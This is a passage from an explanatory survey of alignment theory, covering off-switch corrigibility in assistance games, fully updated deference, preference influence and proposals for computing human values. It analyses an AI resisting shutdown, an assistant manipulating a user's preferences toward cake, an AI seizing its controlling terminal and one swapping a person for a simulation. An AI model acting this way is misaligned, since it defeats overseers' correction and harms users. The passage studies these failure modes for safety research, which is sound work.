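Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument for deferring fails when the system is faulty, which is when a human most needs an off switch. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. That system takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if she tells it to shut down. She therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can hope to gain in the rest.

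A wrong prior has the same effect. Suppose the assistant's prior allows that Ann likes nuts a lot or a little, but not that she is allergic to them. If she reaches for the switch while the assistant is ordering nut bars, it can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

Carey suggests relying on a small, carefully checked piece of code that obeys the shutdown command regardless of what the system believes. In the example, this raises the human's average from below zero to 0.9. A faulty system could still avoid situations where the button works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because even a sound system would then shut down instead of working. A reward equal to what the system expects from continuing works only if avoiding the button would reduce its total reward.

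A machine can be hard to correct even when its prior includes the truth. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second can continue at the side or on top. If the robot gives the first shape a probability of b and sees the person place a block at the side, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the new probability is at most 0.33. The robot then completes the second shape, and the person has no move that can stop it.

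The robot does better if it assumes that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this assumption lets the robot identify her goal after one move, whatever it believed beforehand. Her goal still has to be on the robot's list, so the method would not help with Ann's allergy.

### After the machine has learned all it can

Suppose the assistant has three equally likely theories about what Ann wants from the coming year. Each theory recommends a different plan, which is worth 10 if that theory is true and nothing otherwise. If Ann switches the assistant off and manages alone, she gets 6, because she knows what she wants but is less efficient. Picking a plan now is worth 3.3 on average, so the assistant should prefer being switched off to guessing. It would do better still to stay on, find out which theory is true, and then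 carry out the right plan, which is worth 10.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into an objection to the whole approach. A machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off. Convincing the machine that it can't learn anything more from people wouldn't help, because it would then have no reason to expect their choices to be better than its own. Uncertainty that no observation can resolve doesn't make the machine cautious either, because it maximises the average over the remaining theories as if that average were a fixed goal.

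If one of the three theories is true, Ann loses nothing by this, because the assistant's plan is better for her than managing alone. The danger is that she wants something none of them describes. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a sensible prior never rules out the truth, and that a machine should also ask permission to keep observing unless observing is certain to be harmless. If the machine ended up with a utility function that gave people 99.9 percent of what the true one would, they would still be far better off than without its help.

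Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops asking once more evidence is no longer worth getting, which may be long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten traces the dispute to whether a machine could end up with a model of humans that is wrong and that humans can no longer correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives some reason to think it could. Ann's behaviour alone can't show which of her choices are mistakes, so the assistant's final view would depend on its prior, however long it watched her. Uncertainty about rewards can still make a machine cautious while it has a lot to learn. But if a machine has learned the wrong thing, designers need a safeguard that doesn't depend on its beliefs about people, such as Carey's checked code or Thornley's agents with no preference about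 how long they run.

### Building houses together

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Both get 1 point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 for every mistake.

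PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, largely failed. The assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the human will do next, and a search procedure like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 percent of the house, while the best version of PPO built 7 percent. Some PPO versions rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

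Training such an assistant requires a model of the human. Simulated players that only maximised their reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. The researchers trained the best assistants with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded in 18 sessions. They then used one of these players to compare three kinds of assistant.

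| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict the player's next action | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real players rated AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and an expert human helper at 4.0. They also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

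Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, since annotators can hardly judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The game was also easier for the assistant than Ann's life would be. A program can count the correct blocks, the plan never changes, and the training and test houses came from the same collection, so the experiment didn't test Carey's objection.

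### When a language model should ask

Language models can play assistance games in conversation, where a user's request gives only a partial view of what she wants. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose a method called REVOIR, which works in four steps:

1. A language model lists possible meanings of the request and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
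2. It drafts several actions and several questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's likely answers and estimates how good its action would be after each one.
4. It asks the best question only if this estimate, minus the cost of asking and answering, is higher than the value of acting now.

The method measures how much an answer would improve the action, which can differ from how much the assistant would learn. Asking Ann about her childhood might reveal a lot about her without changing tomorrow's order. The method also accounts for the chance to correct a mistake. If asking about "something sweet" lowers the value to her by 1, asking has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9. If she can exchange a wrong delivery at a loss of 2, ordering cake straight away has an expected value of 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, so the assistant should order without asking.

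On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. General reasoning models asked fewer questions the harder they reasoned, even when asking would have helped. A language model simulated the users, so real people might answer less clearly or lose patience sooner.

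REVOIR assumes that the assistant will act right after the next answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can also be useful because it makes a better second question possible, and trains assistants to work within the amount of effort users choose to give. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) subtracts a fixed penalty for each question from the reward for accuracy, so a question is worth asking only if it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for an assistant that interacts repeatedly with the same person.

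### Preferences the machine can change

In an assistance game, θ is fixed and the human knows it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still finding out what they like by trying options with unknown payoffs. Assistants that took this learning into account helped most of them. Others assumed that people already knew what they liked and only occasionally chose wrongly, and these sometimes did worse than no assistant.

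The assistant may also affect what a person comes to want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change from step to step, partly in response to the machine's actions. They begin with a case much like Ann's. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Designers have to decide which Alice it should serve. If θ₀ stands for her initial preferences, θ_t for those at step t and θ_H for her final ones, they could maximise

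- ΣR_θ₀, which scores every step by her initial preferences,
- ΣR_θt, which scores each step by her preferences at the time, or
- ΣR_θH, which scores every step by her final preferences.

Suppose Ann starts the week careful about her health and rates a day with fruit at 2 and a day with cake at −3. The assistant can bring fruit and leave her opinions alone, or bring cake and tell her not to worry. One day of cake and reassurance makes her carefree for good, and from then on she rates a day with cake at 5 and a day with fruit at 1. The totals over seven days are as follows.

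| Preferences that count | Fruit every day | Cake and reassurance every day | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 14 | −21 | leaves her alone |
| Current | 14 | −3 + 6 × 5 = 27 | talks her round |
| Final | 14 | 35 | talks her round |

An assistant that serves Ann's final preferences would persuade her even if it planned only one day ahead, because it would evaluate that day by the preferences she has after changing her mind. An assistant that serves her current preferences would persuade her if it planned at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for current preferences when the machine can cause one permanent change. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than any average possible without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

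Serving Ann's initial preferences looks safer here, but an assistant that does so blocks changes she wants. Suppose tests show that a daily slice of cake does her no harm, and she changes her mind on her own. The assistant would keep bringing fruit, and if she could buy the cake herself, it would have a reason to talk her out of it. Serving initial preferences can also lead a machine to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into it and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

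We can't tell from the numbers which changes are wanted. If the cake were piano practice, which Ann dislikes on the first day and loves from then on, every figure in the table could stay the same. But the encouragement would then seem kind, and the assistant that leaves her alone would seem to be failing her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other stories. Whether an influence is legitimate may depend on facts that the rewards don't record, such as whether the assistant told the truth.

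### What current systems resemble

According to Carroll and colleagues, existing training methods come close to these objectives. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time serves users' current preferences, because people click on what appeals to them at that moment. Training on human feedback is closer to serving final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it and a model can gain by persuading them. A company could also fit a reward model once and then optimise long conversations against it, which would serve initial preferences. A therapy chatbot built this way might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that its user would otherwise question.

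Some deployed systems behave as this account predicts. Language models flatter the people they talk to, and recommender systems promote clickbait. This shows that systems learn to win approval and attention, but it is weaker evidence that they change what people want, because an annotator who rates a flattering answer highly may have the same preferences afterwards.

Making a system plan less far ahead is an imperfect remedy. It removes slow forms of persuasion, including the kind that takes three days to work on Ann. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a system with a short planning horizon serves more of it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

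### Serving every version of Ann

Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives, and none solves the problem. One scores only the next step, so it still permits clickbait. Another scores each step by the preferences Ann would have had at that point without the assistant, so it never uses preferences that the assistant has helped her improve. A stricter version forbids the assistant to change how her preferences develop at all, and in most of their examples the assistant then does nothing. A designer could instead declare one set of preferences correct, such as what Ann would want if fully informed, but would have to defend that choice.

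They themselves propose allowing a policy only if every version of Ann that could come about rates it at least as highly as having no assistant. Among the policies that pass, the assistant chooses one it cannot improve on for any version of her without making things worse for another. If Ann would have eaten fruit all week without an assistant, careful Ann vetoes the week of cake, because she rates the cake −21 and the fruit 14. But with the same numbers, the Ann who has never enjoyed the piano vetoes the lessons. In many settings, doing nothing is the only policy that passes, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

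## Proposals for computing what a person values

A designer who wants an assistant to do what Ann would want if she were fully informed has to explain how a machine could compute that. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a method in 2004, Stuart Armstrong in 2019 and Vanessa Kosoy in 2022. Each method has to specify what preferences are about, how agents decide and which choices are mistakes. None exists as working software.

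### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a person who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would fulfill the request without giving the person the diamond. Ann made the same kind of mistake when she bought a cake she wrongly thought was sugar-free.

The proposal extends this from one missing fact to everything a person might learn or think through. Its input is a detailed model of every living person, and it has three steps:

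1. Predict what each person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more like the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further in the company of others.
2. Look for wishes that many of these improved people hold strongly and few strongly oppose.
3. Act on those wishes, and leave alone any matter on which the predictions scatter.

The output is a set of shared wishes, which might include a wish for some other system to take over. The method needs no separate translation between Ann's concepts and the machine's, because the improved Ann would learn whatever the machine knows. It also leaves the choice of decision theory open. It treats ignorance, haste and falling short of one's own ideals as errors.

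The improved Ann's wishes may depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose she gives health a weight of 0.5 when she chooses a snack, and picks fruit whenever the weight is above 0.5. An argument about health moves the weight halfway to 1, and an argument about pleasure moves it halfway to 0. If she hears the health argument last, the weight ends at 0.625 and she picks fruit, but if she hears it first, the weight ends at 0.375, which is too low.

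| Order of the arguments | Weight on health | Snack |
|---|---|---|
| Health, then pleasure | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375 | cake |
| Pleasure, then health | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625 | fruit |

Both versions of Ann have heard the same arguments and neither has a fact wrong, so "what she would want if she knew more" has two answers. Averaging them gives 0.5, which doesn't settle what she would want.

Yudkowsky anticipated such scatter and wanted the machine to refrain from acting where it is large. This is safe, but the machine will do very little if the answers to most important questions depend on the path. The amount of scatter also depends on which paths the designer includes. For example, a machine that always presented the health argument last would find that Ann reliably wants fruit.

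A long path can also lead somewhere the present Ann would hate, even if she approves of each step when she reaches it. Yudkowsky proposed considering how hard it would be to explain the final wish to the person as she is now. A strict limit on this difficulty protects her, but it also excludes the surprising conclusions that make reflection worthwhile.

One could copy Ann instead of predicting her improved self. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* imagines a simulated copy of a person that can almost stop time and withdraw to think, and argues that any solution to alignment would in effect do this. The copy's values might drift, but through a process people normally endorse in themselves. The essay adds that brain scanning is decades behind AI, so a machine would have to learn the person's preferences instead. Yudkowsky has also advised against giving the first powerful AI such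 a complicated goal.

### Reading preferences from a person's thoughts

Armstrong's June 2019 research agenda, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*, stays closer to the person as she is. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that preferences can't be distinguished from mistakes by behaviour alone, so the agenda is based on what goes on in a person's head. Its normative assumption is that when someone pictures two situations and judges one better, that judgement is a preference.

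Armstrong, in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, makes this precise. A person thinks with small mental models, each with a few variables. Someone gossiping about four friends, for example, needs six yes-or-no variables for who is sleeping with whom, and twelve more for what each friend believes about the other pairs. Let S and T be two sets of states in such a model. A function J records the person's judgement between them, with

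J(S, T) = −J(T, S).

The sign of J shows which option the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. J is a *partial preference* because it covers only the few comparisons she has in mind. A second function, g, maps each set of states in the model to the possible worlds it describes.

Most of a person's preferences are not in her mind at any given moment. Armstrong's machine would therefore estimate how she would judge a subject if something briefly brought it up, such as a friend's question or an item on television. These imagined situations are called *one-step hypotheticals*. Some of them are about things she has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Each intervention has to be short and the first in a given period, perhaps a week, so that the machine records her values without changing them. Armstrong calls this the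 first tentative step of extrapolated volition.

The one-step method removes the problem of order. The machine would put the health and pleasure arguments each to a hypothetical Ann who hasn't heard the other. It would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and neither would overwrite the other. But it would miss any conclusion she could reach only by combining the two arguments.

To combine the partial preferences, the machine gives each a weight and adds them up. Higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, then raise or lower the weights. Suppose the machine finds the following in Ann:

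| Occasion | Judgement | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| At the counter on Tuesday | a day with cake over a day with fruit | 3 |
| Ordering on Sunday | a day with fruit over a day with cake | 2 |
| Asked to imagine a week without any cake | a week with some cake over a week with none | 1 |
| Asked about her cravings | they should count for less | multiplies the first judgement by m |

If a week has k days with cake and the rest with fruit, its utility, compared with a week of fruit alone, is

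U(k) = k × (3m − 2), plus 1 if k is at least 1.

If "less" means half, each day with cake subtracts 0.5, and the best week has one slice of cake and six days of fruit. Many people would consider that a sensible reading of what Ann said. But if "less" means three quarters, each day with cake adds 0.25, and the best week has cake every day. Ann never mentioned a number, yet the result changes when m passes two thirds.

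False beliefs are easier to handle. If Ann was picturing a sugar-free cake at the counter, g maps her judgement to worlds in which the cake has no sugar, so the judgement doesn't apply to the cake in the shop. Without it, each day with cake lowers the total value by 2, and the assistant orders fruit all week.

Armstrong's method therefore uses the person's own concepts as its ontology, but it relies on g, and finding g is the same problem as matching Ann's words to the machine's variables. The method produces a utility function that any decision theory could use. It treats false beliefs as errors, along with anything the person has a higher-order preference against.

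One reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences* pointed out that somebody may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that J(S, T) = −J(T, S). Armstrong replied that such preferences are conditional on circumstances. The reader accepted this but worried that the model might have other hidden conditions, and doubted that anything in the mind really is a preference. Another reader asked whether people might answer a strange question at random and later defend the answer to appear consistent. Armstrong expects some contradictions, especially on unfamiliar subjects, but thinks the way answers vary with phrasing is informative. The later defence matters less, because the machine only estimates what Ann would say and doesn't ask her.

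The weights are arbitrary, but Armstrong's agenda aims for an adequate utility function and does not assume that a uniquely true one exists. That standard is reasonable for choices about snacks, where one slice of cake more or less does little harm, but it is harder to rely on when a small change in m could decide something irreversible.

### Beliefs that prepare for the worst case

Kosoy's proposal, *Physicalist Superimitation* (which Kosoy has since renamed *Computational Superimitation*), needs much more theory. It appears in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out a programme for researchers to develop a mathematical theory of agents. The theory would let them prove that an AI design is aligned under stated assumptions.

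The theory starts from infra-Bayesian beliefs, which Aryal and colleagues used for their slot machines. In symbols, an agent with a set Θ of probability distributions chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

max_π min_{θ ∈ Θ} E_θ[U | π]

Suppose one shop sends ripe pears 60 percent of the time, and the assistant knows only that another shop's rate is between 30 and 90 percent. If ripe pears are worth 10 and the assistant judges each shop by its lowest possible rate, the first shop is worth 6 and the second is worth 3, so the assistant orders from the first. An agent that averaged the possible rates evenly would find the shops equally good.

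This caution guarantees the agent at least the value it counted on whenever the truth lies in Θ. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan discusses an agent that has the right theory about every second bit in a sequence and no theory about the others. A Bayesian agent that assumes the other bits are fair coin flips, when in fact a third of them are ones, may fail to learn even the part it had a theory for. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid making any assumption about those bits. Kosoy considers this essential for a machine inside the world it models, since it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

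### Which computations the universe runs

An agent like AIXI describes the world in terms of its own inputs, which leads to strange beliefs. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera in Ann's kitchen. The agent gives significant weight to the hypothesis "when every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change", because it is short when written in terms of pixels. It would be much more complicated in terms of physics, because the laws would have to mention one particular camera.

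In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel have the agent describe the universe from outside, then look for places where the universe runs the agent's own program. The agent should expect to see the inputs the program receives there.

This requires a definition of what it means for the universe to run a program. Ogren, in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), gives one in plain terms. Let Γ be a set of "computational universes", each listing a result for every program of interest. Most of these lists contain errors. A physical history is compatible with some subset α of Γ, and it runs a program if every universe in α lists the same result for that program.

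If a history were compatible both with a list that gives 16 as the answer to 7 × 9 and with one that gives 42, nothing in that history could depend on the answer. Nobody in it could have worked out the answer, and it couldn't contain a crate with seven rows of nine pears. A history that does contain such a crate is compatible only with lists that give 63. An agent that was certain of the answer from the start couldn't ask whether the calculation is running, because it would always seem to be. This is one reason the theory needs sets of distributions.

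A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* turns beliefs about computations and physics into beliefs about which computations run. The agent's utility then depends on those computations and their results. Ann enjoying a pear, for example, counts as a program that describes her brain, run with the pear as input. All physicalist agents share this ontology, so it is at least clear what it would mean for Ann and a machine to have the same preferences. The ontology also includes computations inside the machine, so if predicting a miserable Ann in full detail would run the computation that counts as her misery, a machine that cares about her has a reason to predict in less detail.

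### The trouble with running more

In its first version the theory imposed a strange condition on values, the *monotonicity principle*: roughly, running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Its utilities must satisfy

U(neither) ≤ U(red only) ≤ U(both) and U(neither) ≤ U(green only) ≤ U(both).

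The destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, and a selfish agent must consider death worse than any torture. Most people disagree, as Ann does when she would rather have no farm than one that mistreats its pickers.

The condition follows from combining the bridge transform with worst-case reasoning. The original transform never rules out that the universe runs additional programs. Suppose the assistant gives a utility of −10 to the computation that is a picker's suffering. Whichever supplier it chooses, it has to consider the possibility that this computation runs anyway. The worst case is −10 for every supplier, so the assistant has no reason to choose the kinder one.

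When a reader asked how the framework could then describe people, Kosoy answered "I don't know" and listed possible explanations, from boring to weird. A year after the original article, Kosoy still thought every solution required accepting some strange philosophical claim, and called this the strongest objection to the theory.

In 2025 Ogren published a solution, with mathematics by Kosoy. A new bridge transform treats a program as not running unless the physical hypothesis gives a reason why it must. The assistant can now believe that the suffering isn't happening on the kinder supplier's farms, and choose accordingly. One drawback is that making a physical hypothesis more specific can now add possibilities, when it should only remove them. Kosoy also thinks the old principle will still partly limit what such agents can learn. They can confirm that a program is running but can't become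 confident that it isn't, so even if the assistant found no mistreatment, it could never be sure there was none.

### Finding Ann and her goals in the universe

Given a theory of what the universe computes, the proposal takes a prior over hypotheses about the universe as its input. For each hypothesis, the machine would

1. identify all the agents,
2. identify which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or several, and
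3. infer the user's utility function.

The output is the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, where the utility under each hypothesis is that of the hypothesis's user. In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain over the policy.

For the first step, Kosoy needs a measure of how far a policy π is that of an agent. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and let ζ stand for the agent's beliefs. In outline, the measure is

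A(π) = max_{U, ζ} [ min K(π′) − K(U, ζ) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that serves U at least as well as π does, judged by ζ. The score is high if a short description of goals and beliefs fits the policy and it would take a long program to do equally well.

Suppose Ann's goals and beliefs take 300 bits to describe, and the shortest program that serves them as well as she does has 1,000 bits. The score is the difference, 700. A utility function that merely rewards whatever she does would itself take about 1,000 bits to describe, so its score is about 0. If we reverse her goals, she serves them so badly that a program of perhaps 10 bits would do as well, which gives −290. The measure therefore rules out both the greedy planner and the anti-greedy planner that Armstrong and Mindermann described, but it does so by adding the assumption that people are good at getting what they want.

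That assumption causes a problem in Ann's case. If she takes cake at the counter on most days, she is easy to outperform on a goal that ranks fruit above cake, so the measure tends to favour a goal that ranks cake above fruit. Kosoy attributes irrational behaviour to limited computing power, noise or errors that fade with learning. Where preferences change over time, the different versions of a person might cooperate and act as one agent, or the theory might need to be extended.

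Kosoy answers the objection that people have no utility functions by arguing that calling an AI aligned or safe already assumes that people have fairly definite values. Physicists similarly speak of the sun's centre of mass, although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This reply shows that some simplification of people's values is unavoidable, but not that a single utility function is the right one.

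Inferring the utility function is also unsolved. Kosoy expects a perfect inference only when the score grows without limit, and a person with such a score would leave the machine nothing to improve. For a real person, errors in the inferred goals might cancel the advantage the machine is supposed to gain by running more computations than the person can. Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function in a certain sense, but this was false as stated, though other versions may hold.

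The machine could identify Ann as the user by starting up in a room with her, where she sees all its outputs and it watches her through a camera. No other agent would have such a close causal link with it. Kosoy warns that the designers would have to make sure no other agent is in the room. The machine considers only Ann as she was before it could influence her, so it gains nothing by changing her. It could still serve her in new situations, because it models her as a program and can compute what that program would do. But if she later changed her mind for good reasons, the machine would still go by what she valued before.

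### Few people can check it

*The hard core of alignment* argues that all attempts to write down the relationship between a person and a machine get it wrong. For example, a machine that serves whoever uses a certain terminal could seize the terminal and become its own master. Kosoy's early causal link and the restriction to Ann's past are meant to prevent this. The essay objects that Kosoy's assumptions differ from those of other approaches and that very few people understand them well enough to question them. It expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment and then build a superintelligence.

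Kosoy answered that they would build one only if the theory were much more developed and they had extensively validated its assumptions, both in theory and on scaled-down models. Waiting for even stronger evidence would also have to be infeasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. Kosoy welcomes criticism and would support a global moratorium that also bound the team, but does not promise to wait for an academic consensus without a moratorium. The team could therefore be left to judge for itself whether the validation was good enough.

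The work is still at an early stage. Ogren names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap, since proofs that such an agent is safe would depend on how quickly it learns. In the undated funding request *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes a team of two, Kosoy and Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in a year. Kosoy calls the proposal one candidate among possible approaches and lists more basic questions as the team's main focus. *Stringological sequence prediction I*, an April 2026 paper that refers back to the agenda, is likewise about predicting sequences rather than anyone's values.

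### When reflection pays

All three proposals assume that a more considered set of values is worth having. In 2025, decision theorists extended the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to cover the *refinement* of values, which means discovering distinctions that matter to oneself. For example, Ann may value "cake" as a single thing until she notices that some cakes leave her cheerful and others sluggish. Under the extension's value-of-information theorem, refining one's values before a choice never lowers the choice's expected value.

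The core of such a result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence never hurts. Let V(a) be Ann's current value for option a, and V_r(a) her value after a refinement r, which she expects with probability P(r). If V(a) = Σ_r P(r)V_r(a) for every option, then

Σ_r P(r) max_a V_r(a) ≥ max_a V(a).

Suppose fruit is worth 5 to a person and cake 6, but she thinks that on reflection cake will turn out to be worth either 9 or 3, with equal probability. If she chooses now, she takes cake and expects a value of 6. If she reflects first, she will take cake if it is worth 9 and fruit if cake is worth 3, so she expects (9 + 5)/2 = 7.

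This reasoning assumes that reflection takes no time, effort or other resources, that it doesn't change what the options lead to, and that she will act on the refined values. It also assumes that her current values are the average of the values she expects to have. An argument that always raises the weight she gives to health violates this last condition, because she can predict the direction of the change. The inequality therefore does not support the paths that led Ann to cake in one order and to fruit in the other.

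The condition also allows influences it should exclude. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin and, depending on the result, talks her into loving or disliking cake. Her values could move to 9 or 3 as before, and the formula would give the same gain of 1, although she would have learned nothing. Someone still has to decide which changes count as discoveries.

### Assuming as little as possible

The three proposals rest on philosophical claims that nobody can currently settle. For such cases, Worley suggested in *Robustness to Fundamental Uncertainty in AGI Alignment* (2018) that researchers make as few philosophical assumptions as possible and choose the necessary ones so that a wrong guess does the least harm. For instance, a design should not depend on the existence of moral facts that a machine could discover. Worley argued that attempts to align very powerful AI will mostly end in either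 full success or catastrophe, so relying on an approach that fails is a worse mistake than overlooking one that would have worked.

The more assumptions an approach needs, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If it needs two independent assumptions that are each 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that both are true is 81 percent. With five such assumptions, the chance that all are true falls to 59 percent.

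Kosoy's proposal does worst by this rule. It requires, among other things, that people are agents with utility functions, that the measure of agency finds those functions, and that what matters about the world is which computations it runs. Ogren adds that physicalist agents use functional decision theory. An error in the claim about computation would be especially harmful, because it makes no difference in itself to a physicalist agent whether Ann's afternoon takes place in her kitchen or in a computer. The agent might replace her with a simulation and count that as success.

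Armstrong's method assumes less about the nature of the world and doesn't need people to have consistent preferences. Many of its errors would only shift a weight, though we saw that a modest shift can change the result from one slice of cake a week to seven. Extrapolated volition makes almost no assumptions about ontology or decision theory. If reflection doesn't lead people to agree, the machine does little, which is the kind of harmless failure Worley's rule favours. But if the improved Ann has no right to speak for the actual one, people would be governed by wishes that aren't their own.

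Worley's own definition of alignment from the same year breaks the rule, since it assumes that any genuine AI will be conscious. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, every method needs at least one normative assumption. A short list may also mean that some assumptions are hidden. Kosoy's list is long partly because a proof has to state its premises, which lets critics challenge them one at a time. A machine could apply Yudkowsky's phrase about the person Ann wishes she were only if it already knew which of her wishes to count, although the phrase seems to assume little.

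## Whether preferences are the right target

The methods described so far disagree about how to find out what Ann wants, but nearly all of them would have the assistant serve her wants once it knows them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this outlook *preferentist* and break it into four theses:

1. People act so as to satisfy their preferences, at least approximately, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
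2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To align an AI system with one person is to make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. To align it with several people is to make it satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Somebody can hold one thesis without the others, but according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues most approaches to alignment assume at least two.

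*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review published in August 2026, gives some idea of how common the outlook is. Of the 94 papers on value alignment it covered, 79 percent neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent of the papers, principles did so in 9 percent, and 87 percent relied on maximising utility. In 91 percent, the reviewers could not tell whose values the system was supposed to follow. One exception was the paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which says that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers.

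The sample probably overstates the dominance of preferences. The reviewers drew it from papers of 2016 to 2024 that cite four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback. They also found it hard to answer their first question, whether a paper defined value. Two readers agreed 75 percent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

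### The reasons behind a ranking

Suppose Ann and Ben both prefer fruit to cake, Ann because fruit is healthier and Ben because it is cheaper. If a shop then starts selling a sugar-free cake that costs more than the fruit, Ann might switch to it, but Ben has no reason to. An assistant that knows only their original rankings can't predict this difference, because the rankings are the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this kind of gap to object to the first thesis. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. "Preferable" is a *thin* concept, because it means only that one option is better than another. Health, honesty and beauty are *thick* concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

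Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise two objections to scoring each option on features such as health and price and adding up the scores. First, some values are hard to treat as features. To judge whether an act was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought her closer to it. Second, adding up scores assumes that people can always trade one value against another. In their example, somebody must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no rate at which she would trade political freedom for material security.

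One proposal divides a decision involving several values into three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as the situation allows, and finally chooses. The second stage may leave some options unranked.

This objection matters less for small decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to be willing to trade off their values in narrow tasks such as buying groceries. A reward function may therefore serve well enough for Ann's weekly order, but relying on one becomes a problem when the same assistant helps her decide whether to emigrate.

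### Preferences no one should act on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the dispute over money pumps and incomplete preferences to argue against the second thesis, but they think the deeper problem is that expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences without explaining which preferences are acceptable. For example, a man who wants to poison his neighbour's dog can obey every axiom. The theory also doesn't settle whether a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency.

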